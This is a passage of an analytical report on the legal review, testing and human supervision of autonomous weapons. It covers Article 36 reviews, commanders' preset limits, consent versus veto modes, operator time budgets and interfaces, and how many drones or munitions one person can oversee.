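The department recommends different tests for different human roles. When a person approves each action, testers should examine whether the interface gives that person enough to make an informed decision. When a person only supervises, they should check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person responds effectively. When nobody supervises the weapon, they should test whether it stays within its commander's intent. The department wants trials to account for stress, workload and fatigue, and considers questionnaires about how operators felt insufficient. It admits that its measures for people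 working with autonomous systems are immature, and that they depend on human responses being fairly predictable, which may not be true under stress.

An interface is expensive to change late in development. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends early testing of how people and machines work together, to avoid costly rework. The think tank CNAS (2025) wants programme offices to agree on measures with testers and operators from the start, because technical scores may not match performance in operations. In later operational tests, forces use the system under realistic conditions. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for these tests on autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

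Trials with operators can still measure the wrong thing. Aerospace America describes an exercise at Nellis Air Force Base in which AI software helped battle managers work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable. On average, they made decisions in a seventh of the time, and they also dealt with more dilemmas and found better solutions. The software was a decision-support system, but testers might use similar measures for an autonomous weapon with a human supervisor. The testers would also need to count how many wrong recommendations people caught, because people can decide faster by checking less.

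### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies from the first study of a weapon, through its development and purchase, until it enters service. A state buying a weapon cannot rely on a review by the seller or by another state.

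The protocol does not prescribe who carries out the review. Buchan explains that the reviewer may be a standing committee, a single official or a commander with a legal adviser, provided they know the law and understand the weapon well enough. The Pentagon's 2023 directive separately requires three senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The research chief joins them for the first approval and the acquisition chief for the second.

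More than 170 states are party to the protocol, but few are known to carry out reviews. SIPRI (2017) knew of only a very limited number with a formal review mechanism. Buchan gives a figure of fewer than 20 countries, citing a 2019 article in The Strategist, *Keeping up with conflict*. That count is old, and the true number may be higher because states usually keep reviews secret, but even twice as many would be less than a quarter of the parties.

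The United States and Israel review weapons without being parties to Additional Protocol I, but the United States does so as policy and denies that Article 36 binds non-parties as customary law. Buchan argues that all states must still review weapons before fielding them, because the Geneva Conventions oblige them to ensure respect for IHL. Some governments have begun to compare methods. Australia convened expert meetings in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025, where officials presented their national practices, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

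Reviewers of AI weapons rely heavily on test results that they may not be able to explain. A weapon may have distinguished combatants from civilians very well in trials, but Buchan writes that if nobody knows how it did so, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". He would leave it to technical experts to show that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, reviewers may have to impose strict conditions or reject the weapon.

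His example is an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it works. The base-rate example suggests adding the expected mix of military and civilian objects to the checklist, since a commander who checks only the speed, ground and weather could still send the weapon where most of its alarms are false.

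A review could also cover the operator and the interface. Article 36 covers "means" of warfare, and Buchan concludes that these include software that only recommends targets, because it directly affects an army's offensive capability. If so, the screen on which an operator approves or stops an attack should also count as a means of warfare. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a review of a missile system should consider a targeting sensor installed as part of it. An American reviewer might leave the screen out, however, because the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and a 1979 US Army definition limits weapon systems to components that directly injure or damage.

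Reviewers have to judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, not by possible misuse. This is probably the best legal reason to include the operator in the review. If trials show that tired operators approve nearly every alarm, that is the expected use, even if the manual requires them to check. Reviewers would need the results of trials with ordinary crews, a record of what the screen showed them, and the time they had for each decision. They could then approve the weapon on condition that each operator handles no more than a set number of alarms, or that the screen shows an image of the target as well as a symbol.

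Buchan wants reviewers to consider whether a weapon makes the rules on attacks harder to follow, though he accepts that commanders are often best placed to apply them. A confusing screen makes the rules harder to follow, so reviewers have reason to consider crew workload, even if a government might object that this is the commander's responsibility.

### Updates and learning after fielding

A review covers the weapon as it was on the day of approval, but software changes often. Under the American directive, testers must check after each change that critical safety features still work, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order further tests of any new operating state. The armed service that owns the weapon must also monitor whether changes in the environment call for new tests. A shift in the base rate can make an unchanged weapon much less reliable. Users may also find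 new tasks for a weapon. The GBU-12 is a laser-guided bomb designed for targets such as buildings, but American crews began to drop it on moving vehicles.

Lawyers disagree about when a change requires a new legal review. Buchan requires one only after a material change, and rejects continuous review throughout a weapon's life. Making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel would not be material, but turning defensive cyber software into software that attacks the enemy's networks would. Australia intends to continue its reviews of autonomous weapons after they enter service. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS proposed that states should review modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots wants to delete "significant" because the word is too open to permissive readings.

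It is hard to tell in advance whether a software change is significant. In the example above, moving from the strict to the loose threshold alters a single number but produces ten times as many false alarms on the mostly civilian road. Retraining a recogniser on new pictures may change its behaviour in ways that its developers did not intend. It is sensible to repeat the tests after every change that affects recognition, and then to repeat the legal review if the results differ from those that supported the approval. Test results would then determine which changes count as "significant", making the word's vagueness less harmful.

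This does not work for a weapon that keeps learning in the field, because it has no fixed version to test. The Department of Defense describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches, learns to avoid brown surfaces, and from then on avoids other brown ground too. Such a system can also lose what it learned in training about situations that rarely come up. After months in a desert without ambulances, a weapon might no longer recognise one. According to the department, test results for these systems describe them only at the time of the test.

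The GGE's draft would have required that a weapon be unable to significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. It is unclear whether a weapon's learned criteria for recognizing a truck count as mission parameters. In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, Vestner and Borgesano (2025) draw on legal reviews of cyber weapons, which also evolve, to work out when a learning system needs a new review. A simpler solution is to let weapons record data in the field but update their software only after developers have retrained and tested a new version at home. The weapons then adapt more slowly, which is a disadvantage against an enemy who changes tactics every week.

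Armies at war will find even that slow. The Department of Defense poses a case in which commanders urgently want a system for an operation and it might save lives, but some of the expected conditions remain untested and the system has already misbehaved several times. The department does not say whether they should use it. HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026) records that in April 2026 the ICRC brought lawyers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv to discuss how states can review weapons when many different groups develop and modify them. A unit that changes its drones' software between missions cannot wait for a central review of each change, and Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers have the technical knowledge to review complex AI themselves. A central reviewer could instead approve a range of thresholds and target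 profiles in advance, so that the unit would need a new review only to go outside that range.

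## Limits that commanders set before launch

A commander who cannot steer a weapon after launch can still decide beforehand what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. Suppose a legal review has cleared a loitering munition with three target profiles and up to an hour of flight. For one attack, the commander picks the profile for rocket launchers and draws a box of 4 by 4 kilometres around the wood where the launchers are thought to be. The commander also sets the munitions to disarm after 15 minutes and releases two rather than ten.

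The target type determines which harmless objects the weapon could mistake for a target, and the area determines which of those it can reach. The time limit restricts how much can change on the ground before a strike. The cap on engagements limits the total damage. If each strike has a 3 per cent chance of hitting the wrong object, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error in ten strikes is about 26 per cent. However, errors often have a common cause. If the target profile also matches a local make of farm trailer, ten munitions may hit ten trailers before anyone notices.

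### Where the limits fit in military targeting

In Western armies, many people contribute to these choices over weeks or months. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof (2018) studied NATO's doctrine for *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, took part in targeting courses and war games, and spoke to more than fifty practitioners. She describes targeting as a cycle of six phases, which can overlap. The last column below applies her account to an autonomous weapon:

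| Phase | What NATO staff do | Limits they could set on an autonomous weapon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Turn political aims into military tasks | Kinds of target to leave alone, restrictions on civilian harm |
| 2. Target development | Analyse, check and rank targets | Target profile, places the weapon must not strike |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Match weapons to targets and estimate civilian harm | Type and number of munitions |
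| 4. Decision and assignment | Approve targets and assign them to units | Conditions that the unit must observe |
| 5. Planning and execution | Plan the mission in detail and carry it out | Exact area, start time, duration and number of engagements |
| 6. Assessment | Check the effects and lawfulness of the attack | Changes for the next attack |

NATO's member governments approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots, before the first phase of targeting. Ekelhof therefore argues that target selection takes place over several phases, while the debate on autonomous weapons focuses mostly on the fifth, when a weapon is used. She would rather discuss autonomy in the whole process, including the software that intelligence staff use, because she estimates that they do 85 to 90 per cent of the work.

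NATO's process involves more than a lone operator and a machine, but it works best for targets that people have already found. In the second phase, staff check that the intelligence about a target is right and that the target still serves the function they believed it did. They can do this for a particular depot, but for a munition that will search a set area for any launcher, they can check only that launchers are probably there and that nothing else in the area fits the target profile. Nobody checks the individual object, so the limits on the munition's search area and time have to make up for that.

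Staff may also need many months to analyse an enemy's air defences or fuel supply as a system, and Ekelhof reports that doing so in peacetime is politically sensitive. NATO could therefore run out of prepared targets within days or weeks of a war starting, and would then mostly be reacting to events. It would be most tempted to use a munition that finds its own targets at that point, when its staff may know little about the area they are sending it to.

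Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that weapons can lawfully perform targeting tasks without direct human input in many situations, if the state follows steps like NATO's and people still decide when and how to use the weapon given the conditions at the time. This conclusion does not transfer easily to a ship's gun defending against missiles. Ekelhof leaves self-defence out of her analysis because crews have no time for an elaborate process, so they depend on limits set well before the threat appeared.

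### Controls on the weapon, its surroundings and its use

SIPRI and the ICRC jointly studied what human control requires in practice. Their report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), distinguishes three kinds of control.

Control over the weapon's parameters of use covers limits on target type, area and duration, and on the size and number of warheads. Staff can load a list of schools and hospitals that the weapon must not strike. They can also set a fail-safe that makes the weapon disarm, destroy itself or fly to a chosen place if it malfunctions or leaves its area.

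The second is control over the environment, which mostly means keeping civilians out. At sea or in the air, a force can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft by radio. On land it can put up barriers and signs. The third is control through human-machine interaction during use, where someone supervises the weapon and can intervene or switch it off.

Commanders can sometimes make up for weak control of one kind by strengthening another. If the enemy is likely to jam the radio link, supervision may fail when it is most needed, so the commander needs a narrower target profile and a reliable fail-safe. If missiles arrive too fast for a crew to judge each one, the crew relies on a simple target profile and a cleared stretch of sea. Boulanin and colleagues tried out scenarios like these at a 2019 workshop and concluded that no single combination of controls suits every situation.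 They think human supervision is necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings.

Control over the environment seems to be the weakest of the three on land. Armies fenced minefields and posted warning signs, but this did not protect civilians well enough, and many states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. A barrier also doesn't relieve the commander of any legal duty, and a farmer who ignores a warning sign is still a civilian.

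Experts at the workshop disagreed about whether better machines might one day make these controls unnecessary, but both sides accepted all three kinds as the minimum in practice. This suggests that governments could agree on measures without first settling that question.

### How knowledge goes stale

All limits set in advance depend on what the commander knew at the time. Ekelhof points out in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) that even an attack on a fixed target takes place in changing surroundings. Her example is a crewed F-16 sent to bomb a military compound. The pilot may notice a change on arrival, but an autonomous munition will detect only what its designers built it to detect.

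A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how quickly a survey can go out of date. A drone surveys the 4 by 4 kilometre box and finds no civilians. Civilians then enter at random, at an average rate of 0.02 per minute, or one every 50 minutes. The chance that nobody enters in a given minute is about 98 per cent, but the chance that nobody enters for 60 minutes in a row is only about 30 per cent. The chance that at least one civilian has entered after *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−0.02*t*), where e is about 2.718. This is about 10 per cent after 5 minutes and 70 per cent after an hour.

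A smaller box helps, though by less than its area suggests. If people cross the boundary evenly on all sides, the rate depends on the length of the boundary. A box of 2 by 2 kilometres has a quarter of the area but half the boundary, so the rate falls by half:

| Box | After 5 minutes | After 15 minutes | After 60 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 by 4 km | 10% | 26% | 70% |
| 2 by 2 km | 5% | 14% | 45% |
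| 1 by 1 km | 2% | 7% | 26% |

The boundary's location may matter more than its length. If nearly everyone arrives by one road, shrinking the box around that road barely lowers the rate at which people enter. Moving the box off the road might cut that rate from 0.02 to 0.002 a minute, which would leave only an 11 per cent chance of anyone entering within an hour.

The chance that someone has entered the area also grows between the last survey and launch. If the survey is 20 minutes old when a munition takes off for a 15-minute flight, that chance is 50 per cent by the end of the flight. Cutting the flight to 5 minutes lowers it to 39 per cent, but repeating the survey just before launch lowers it to 26 per cent, so in this case a commander does better to repeat the survey.

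The formula leaves a lot out, and the omissions do not all point the same way:

- It counts people who have since left. If each person stays for ten minutes, the chance that someone is in the box at any one moment levels off at about 18 per cent, even though 70 per cent of such boxes will have had a visitor within the hour.
- It measures presence, not harm. If each person arrives in a vehicle that the weapon has a 2 per cent chance of striking by mistake, the chance of such a strike within an hour is about 2 per cent. People standing near a real target are an additional risk.
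- It assumes that the survey was right. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the drone missed someone indoors, the risk never falls below 5 per cent, however short the flight.
- It treats arrivals as steady and independent. Refugees travel in groups, and the attack itself may drive people into the box.

The rate is also a guess unless somebody has watched the area for some time. Nor can a commander calculate what risk to accept, because the law does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies. Still, the model raises a problem for the ICRC's proposal to allow autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent. Outside a few places such as the open sea, their absence is only probable and becomes less so every minute, so a commander applying the rule would need to know what probability is high enough.

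### Confining the weapons to objects that are military by nature

A target's status can also change. Under IHL, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A tank qualifies by nature. A hill may qualify by location, a hotel by use while troops sleep in it, and a bridge by purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it.

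The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, because their status is the most stable and the easiest to detect. A hotel used by troops can lose its status as a military objective when they leave, yet look the same to a sensor. Identifying a target by its purpose requires working out how the enemy intends to use it. An enemy submarine is easier to identify because a merchant ship is unlikely to match its signature.

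The restriction would not prevent every misidentification, and the ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if someone activates a weapon where they can reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. The commander therefore still has to limit the area where the weapon operates.

A government could object that the restriction forbids attacks that are lawful today. The loss is small for bridges and hotels, since a commander can pick out a specific one and send an ordinary guided missile. The restriction would matter more for vehicles, especially in wars against armed groups that move in pick-up trucks and own few tanks. A military that expects to fight such groups would give up much of the weapon's usefulness. However, fighters and civilians drive the same kinds of trucks in these wars, so the weapon would be least reliable there.

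### Weapons that target people

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. Stop Killer Robots (2026), which also wants a ban, says states have not dealt with the issue. The proposed wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would depend on what triggers the weapon, so a munition that recognises a tank and kills the crew would remain legal.

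The legal argument is that a person's status depends on their intentions and changes quickly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. Soldiers may not attack him as a participant in the fighting if he wants to sell the weapons for private gain, but they may if he is taking them to the enemy. A camera would record the same theft in both cases.

Soldiers who surrender, or who are defenceless because of wounds or sickness, are also protected. To spare them, a weapon would have to recognise them. Although there is no single agreed way to surrender, its designers could train software to look for raised arms, a white cloth or a dropped rifle, and have it watch for several seconds before deciding. This might work for a soldier standing in the open in daylight, but it would work less well through smoke, at night, or if the soldier has an injured arm.

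The chance of at least one mistake also grows with the number of surrenders. If the software recognises 90 per cent of surrenders and five soldiers give up separately, the chance that the weapon spares all five is only 59 per cent. States could raise this chance by agreeing on a gesture or radio signal that machines can detect reliably, but every soldier would have to know it and be able to give it.

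Injury is harder to recognise because an unconscious soldier may give no signal. Someone lying still might be wounded, asleep, hiding or taking aim. If the weapon spares everyone who lies still, enemy soldiers will soon learn to lie down to avoid attack, but otherwise it will kill unconscious soldiers. A human soldier faces the same uncertainty but can sometimes wait, shout or move closer.

Even a munition that could recognize surrender could not take prisoners, and a second munition might arrive a minute after the first had turned away. The ICRC warns that using autonomous weapons in swarms could amount to denying quarter, the war crime of fighting so as to leave no survivors. Boulanin and colleagues add that even a weapon programmed to respect a white flag would remove the user's freedom to show mercy when the law permits killing.

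As with the argument from dignity, the obvious comparison is artillery. Shells do not recognise surrender either, but an observer can tell the gunners to stop. The argument from surrender is strongest against a drone that hunts individuals at close range, where a soldier would often have seen the raised hands. Boulanin and colleagues did not call for a ban. They thought weapons aimed at people would probably need human supervision or direct human control in all circumstances, which would still allow a supervised weapon of this kind.

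### Why some states resist fixed limits

*Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) describes a meeting on 28 May 2025 at which several governments gave their views on such limits. Russia said that states can exercise control by limiting the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of use. This list is almost the same as the one in the ICRC (2022) position on autonomous weapons. Unlike the ICRC, Russia wants to let each state decide the forms and methods of control.

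The United States rejects control as a standard. It accepted that control of a weapon is one way to comply with IHL, but said there are others. It wanted the group to spell out existing legal rules and practical measures for following them. Australia agreed that control is a means of complying with the law and not a separate duty, but supported "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a compromise. France favoured limits on time, space and objectives, but wanted them defined according to the situation.

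The case for commanders' discretion is good for area and duration. An hour may be safe over open sea but far too long beside a refugee route, so a fixed time limit in a treaty would be wrong nearly everywhere. The case for discretion is much weaker for target types, since a rule against targeting people requires no local knowledge. States have accepted precise limits on weapons before. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban only if, among other things, they contain fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single target object and able to destroy itself. However, the United States and Russia have not joined that treaty.

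At the May 2025 meeting, Human Rights Watch criticised reliance on preset limits, saying that their value depends on how far ahead people set them and that people should exercise control at the time of the attack. It also doubted that autonomous weapons would stay in the remote places where they might be safe, since weapons tend to spread once they exist. The ICRC shares that worry and expects that police forces and armed groups could acquire weapons built to target people.

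Anyone who judges weapons only by their effects could also object that a permanent ban would lead to more deaths if machines one day recognised surrender better than frightened soldiers do. The ICRC replies that prohibitions work best before armies field a weapon, as with blinding lasers in 1995, and that a ban would reflect present practice, in which militaries use autonomous weapons against objects. The drone attack near Bakhmut suggests that this description is already out of date. In the July 2026 draft, the GGE's chair also dropped the restriction to objects that are military by nature.

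## Supervising, approving and stopping an engagement

Limits set before launch apply whether or not anyone is watching. If the weapon also has a link to an operator, the operator can monitor it and sometimes stop it. The screen typically shows a map with the weapon's position, a picture or track from its sensors, and a symbol for anything that matches the target profile. The controls may let the operator approve or reject a target, move the search area, take over the steering or abort. How useful these controls are depends largely on what the weapon does if the operator does nothing.

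### Consent and veto

A human in the loop has to consent to each engagement, while a human on the loop has only a limited time to veto it. The two modes produce the same strikes if the operator looks at every alarm and judges it correctly.

They diverge when attention lapses. Suppose a weapon raises 100 alarms, of which 80 are real targets and 20 are false. The operator judges correctly whenever he looks (a generous assumption), and the alarms he misses are a random sample:

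| Share of alarms the operator looks at | Consent mode: real targets and false ones struck | Veto mode: real targets and false ones struck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 80 and 0 | 80 and 0 |
| 90% | 72 and 0 | 80 and 2 |
| 50% | 40 and 0 | 80 and 10 |

When an operator's attention lapses in consent mode, the army loses a chance to hit a target, and commanders will soon notice that the weapon is underperforming. In veto mode, the weapon hits just as many real targets with a distracted operator as with an alert one, so the lapse may go unnoticed until somebody investigates a wrongful strike.

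In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) calls it unreasonable to expect constant vigilance from people in supervisory roles. Designers can give operators tasks to help them stay attentive, such as searching the picture for particular objects or answering prompts about the system's status. But one expert Puscas interviewed said that in command centres something can happen suddenly after a long quiet period, and that catching up isn't easy even with a good interface.

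The usual argument for veto mode is speed. If a missile is heading for a ship, a crew that fails to press a button in time may lose the ship, while a shell fired by mistake over open sea will probably hit nobody. A mistake is far more serious when friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. In 2003, American Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Puscas writes that the operators had 10 seconds to veto the computer's solution, that their displays were confusing and sometimes wrong, and that they had not been trained enough. Speed is a much weaker argument for a munition that searches for trucks, since it can usually circle once more while someone checks the image.

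### A time budget

The machine's work takes up part of the few seconds a ship's crew has to respond. Suppose a radar detects a missile 3,000 metres away, closing at 300 metres a second, so it will arrive in 10 seconds. The software takes 4 seconds to track it, and the weapon takes 2 seconds to respond to an order. That leaves the operator 4 seconds to notice the alarm, read the display, decide and press a button.

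Even this estimate is optimistic. The person has only 2 seconds if the gun must hit the missile at least 600 metres away to keep fragments off the ship. If the missile flies at 500 metres a second, it arrives in 6 seconds, and the machine's own work takes all of that time.

The operator could be given more time in a few ways. A radar that detected the missile at 4,800 metres would give the operator 10 seconds instead of 4. The display could also show the track from the moment of detection, so that the operator could start assessing it while the software is still tracking. This would give the operator up to 8 seconds, though the early data would be less reliable. Shortening the tracking is riskier because the software would have fewer measurements for telling a missile from an aircraft.

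A person with 4 seconds can perhaps check one thing, such as whether a friendly aircraft is due on that bearing. The crew has to make any other checks earlier, when deciding whether to switch the gun to automatic.

### What the operator needs to see

Puscas draws on the technical literature to require that operators be able to observe the system's status, predict its behaviour and influence it. For a radar-hunting munition with a radio link, a symbol marked "radar" would barely meet the requirement to observe status. The operator would also need the source's position on a map that shows airports, how well the signal fits the stored pattern, and how old the data are. A munition that hunts vehicles should also send the camera picture.

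The confidence score is harder to get right. Puscas asks what an operator should do with an "87% probability" that something is a legitimate target. It is unclear whether 87 per cent is enough, what the other 13 per cent consists of, or whether the screen should display certainty or uncertainty. The recogniser's score may also not be the probability that the operator takes it for, as the example of the mostly civilian road showed. But Puscas cites studies in which information about a system's uncertainty improved people's performance, including when they had to take over from the system. A display might be more useful if it named the most likely alternative, such as "weather radar", because an operator can check that against a map.

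The operator also has to know what will happen next. In veto mode, the operator needs a countdown to firing and a clear sign that the weapon will fire unless they veto it. Cummings and Mitchell used a display of this kind in a 2008 experiment with simulated aircraft. For 30 seconds before an aircraft armed or fired, a box appeared beside its timeline, yellow for arming and red for firing, and the operator could veto the action.

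But more information can also make things worse. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Puscas attributes this partly to an overcomplicated display that made the crew think the airliner was descending towards them, and partly to excessive trust in the ship's combat system. The 2012 version of the American directive required interfaces to be "readily understandable to trained operators", but many specialists object that simplifying a screen to meet this requirement may only hide the complexity from its user. Operators under attack also don't have time to read explanations of the software's reasoning.

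Operators need training beforehand to learn what the screen cannot show them, including where the weapon tends to fail and what it will do in each mode. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the GGE, calls users' functional understanding of a system a key component of meaningful human control. A US Army psychologist whom Puscas quotes considers an automated weapon "a de facto fully automated system" if its crew lacks such training, whatever controls they have.

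Recent interface research has mostly been about flying. *FleetScape* (2026) describes a mixed-reality model of the terrain that six experienced pilots used to supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. It found that layered spatial displays helped the pilots keep track of the situation. In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026), 14 people steered a simulated swarm by moving their upper bodies. They finished 19.4 per cent faster than with an ordinary transmitter, but the experiment detected no difference in accuracy or total workload. Neither task required anyone to decide whether an object was a lawful target, so the results provide little evidence about approving strikes.

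### Handing control back

Many systems hand control to a person when the software can't handle a situation. The person then has to work out what the machine was doing, what has gone wrong and what to do about it. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, participants took an average of 81.5 seconds from selecting an aircraft in trouble to sending it a solution. They were replanning a mission, so the figure does not apply directly to a decision to fire, but it is about twenty times the 4 seconds in the time budget. A person who gets control that late can do little with it, although investigators may well treat that person as having been in charge.

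Confusion about who is in control is a separate danger. Puscas describes research on self-driving cars that found drivers crashed when they believed the car was more automated than it was at that moment. With a weapon, an operator might think that the munition will wait for approval when it is actually in veto mode, or that it will defend the ship when it is actually waiting for a command. The display therefore needs to show the current mode at all times, and the software should confirm that someone has taken over before it gives up control. *FleetScape* reports that its display made switches between manual and autonomous control clearer to the pilots.

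A planned handover is much easier than an emergency one because the person knows roughly when it is coming and can prepare for it. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software plans the routes for a group of cargo drones. The drones fly there without GPS, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. These are delivery flights, but an army could organise strikes in the same way, with software handling the approach and a person controlling the attack.

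### Lost links and late aborts

If the link fails, a weapon in consent mode holds its fire, unless someone has programmed it to switch modes. A weapon in veto mode fires because it receives no veto. Designers can prevent this by having the control station send a regular signal and programming the weapon to treat a missing signal as a veto, but an enemy with a jammer can then stop the attack.

Some military planners would rather let a weapon's autonomy increase when it loses its communications link. Puscas mentions a US Air Force report on "flexible autonomy", in which control can pass from the airman to the machine under built-in criteria, for example when the airman loses the connection or there is too little time for a person to decide. Such a weapon might be under close human control in testing but under none at the front if the enemy jams the link. Commanders and legal reviewers should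 therefore assess the weapon in the mode it uses without a link.

Aircraft can keep working without contact with their commander. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and military operations, describes trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, even when communications were offline and GPS was unavailable. While communications were down, this supervision can only have consisted of a plan the commander had already given the aircraft.

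Even with a good link, an abort command works only if it arrives early enough. Suppose a munition begins its dive 1,000 metres from the target at 50 metres a second, so it will hit in 20 seconds. If it needs 4 seconds to pull up safely, the command must arrive by second 16. If the picture takes a second to reach the operator and the command takes a second to travel back, the operator cannot stop the strike in response to anything that happens after second 14, however fast they react. An operator who needs 3 seconds to recognise a child and press the button can respond only to what happens in the first 11 seconds.

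If the munition cannot land or disarm itself after an abort, the operator also has to choose another place for it to crash.

States have been cautious about requiring abort functions. A GGE chair's summary from April 2021, which Puscas reprints, noted that there might always be a point after which nobody could intervene, and that requiring a way to deactivate a weapon might go further than what states require of the weapons they already use. Shells and unguided rockets can't be deactivated after firing, but gunners fire them at a place they have chosen. Users have much more reason to change their minds about a munition that circles for half an hour looking for a target.

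### How many machines can one person oversee?

Supervision gets harder when one operator has several weapons to watch. The standard estimate of how many machines a person can handle comes from two computer scientists, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, published in 2003. They call this number the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, for which a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and on the interaction time that a person then needs to put it right:

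fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a machine can be left alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5. While the first machine works alone for a minute, the operator can attend to four others for 15 seconds each.

The operator in this example is always busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped markedly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, the operator can safely handle at most three machines, because each takes up 15 seconds of every 75. Three machines keep the operator busy for 60 per cent of the time, and four for 80 per cent.

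The two times in the formula also change with the number of machines. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing takes longer with every robot added. If scanning takes an extra second per machine, an operator with five machines needs 20 seconds per interaction, and the fan-out falls to 60/20 + 1 = 4. Neglect time tends to be shorter than engineers expect, because users step in early when they see trouble coming or don't trust the robot. In Olsen and Wood's simulations the benefit of more robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), although the plateau probably depends heavily on the task.

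The formula also assumes that machines need help one at a time and that the operator notices at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that a machine spends waiting because the operator is busy with another or has not noticed the problem:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting, the five machines in the example become 60/30 + 1 = 3.

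They tested this with 12 people, most of them cadets or officers, who each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Each participant used one of four levels of automation, from a plain table of times to the veto mode with its 30-second window, and completed an easier session with seven unexpected changes of plan and a harder one with 13. Including the waiting times lowered the predicted capacity in the harder session by 36 to 67 per cent. It fell by 36 per cent even in veto mode, where the software did the arming and firing.

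Operators' failure to notice that an aircraft needed them accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. These percentages are rough, because there were three people at each level of automation. One group had software that recommended ways to avoid busy periods, which was meant to reduce workload, but they did badly because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft.

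Sudden changes in the number of drones may also matter. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people short clips of simulated drone flocks and asked which colour of drone had vanished. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but participants did worse after a jump of eight or more. They tended to report a higher workload after small reductions than when the number had stayed the same. The task is simpler than supervising weapons, but the results suggest an operator who takes over a colleague's drones should get them a few at a time.

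### Swarms

People have supervised a hundred machines, although these estimates imply that nobody could. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on a DARPA exercise in November 2021 at a US Army urban training site. Two commanders took turns directing a swarm of ground robots and small aircraft through a virtual-reality headset. Their estimated workload crossed the overload threshold often but briefly, in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates, and they completed their missions.

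They managed it by commanding groups. A commander would order surveillance of a building, and software would pick suitable vehicles nearby and plan their routes. According to Oregon State University, Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that giving one command to many robots greatly reduces the interaction time for each, which raises the fan-out.

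But the exercise made identification easy. Coded tags on walls and boxes stood for enemies, civilians and explosives, and the robots looked up each code in a table, so no commander had to decide from a blurred image whether a man was carrying a rifle or a spade. The result is good evidence that one person can direct a hundred robots, but it does not show that a person could check the targets of that many weapons before they strike.

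The fan-out formula has the same limitation, because it measures only whether machines keep performing. A munition that takes 15 seconds to launch and then searches for targets on its own for 30 minutes has a fan-out of 1,800/15 + 1 = 121. One person could keep 121 of them in the air, but that person's ability to stop a wrong strike depends on how often the munitions find a possible target.

Suppose that 100 munitions each report a match once every ten minutes on average, and that an operator needs 15 seconds to check one. The swarm produces ten matches a minute, but the operator can check only four. In consent mode, the other six munitions hold their fire and the swarm slows to the operator's pace. In veto mode with a short window, six strikes a minute go ahead without a check. A commander who wants the swarm's full speed will therefore be tempted to choose veto mode when the operator is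 least able to use the veto.

Ten munitions would produce an average of only one match a minute. If the matches come at random, there is still a 22 per cent chance that another arrives during a 15-second check. Matches will cluster more than that in practice, because a column of vehicles may trigger matches from several munitions at once.

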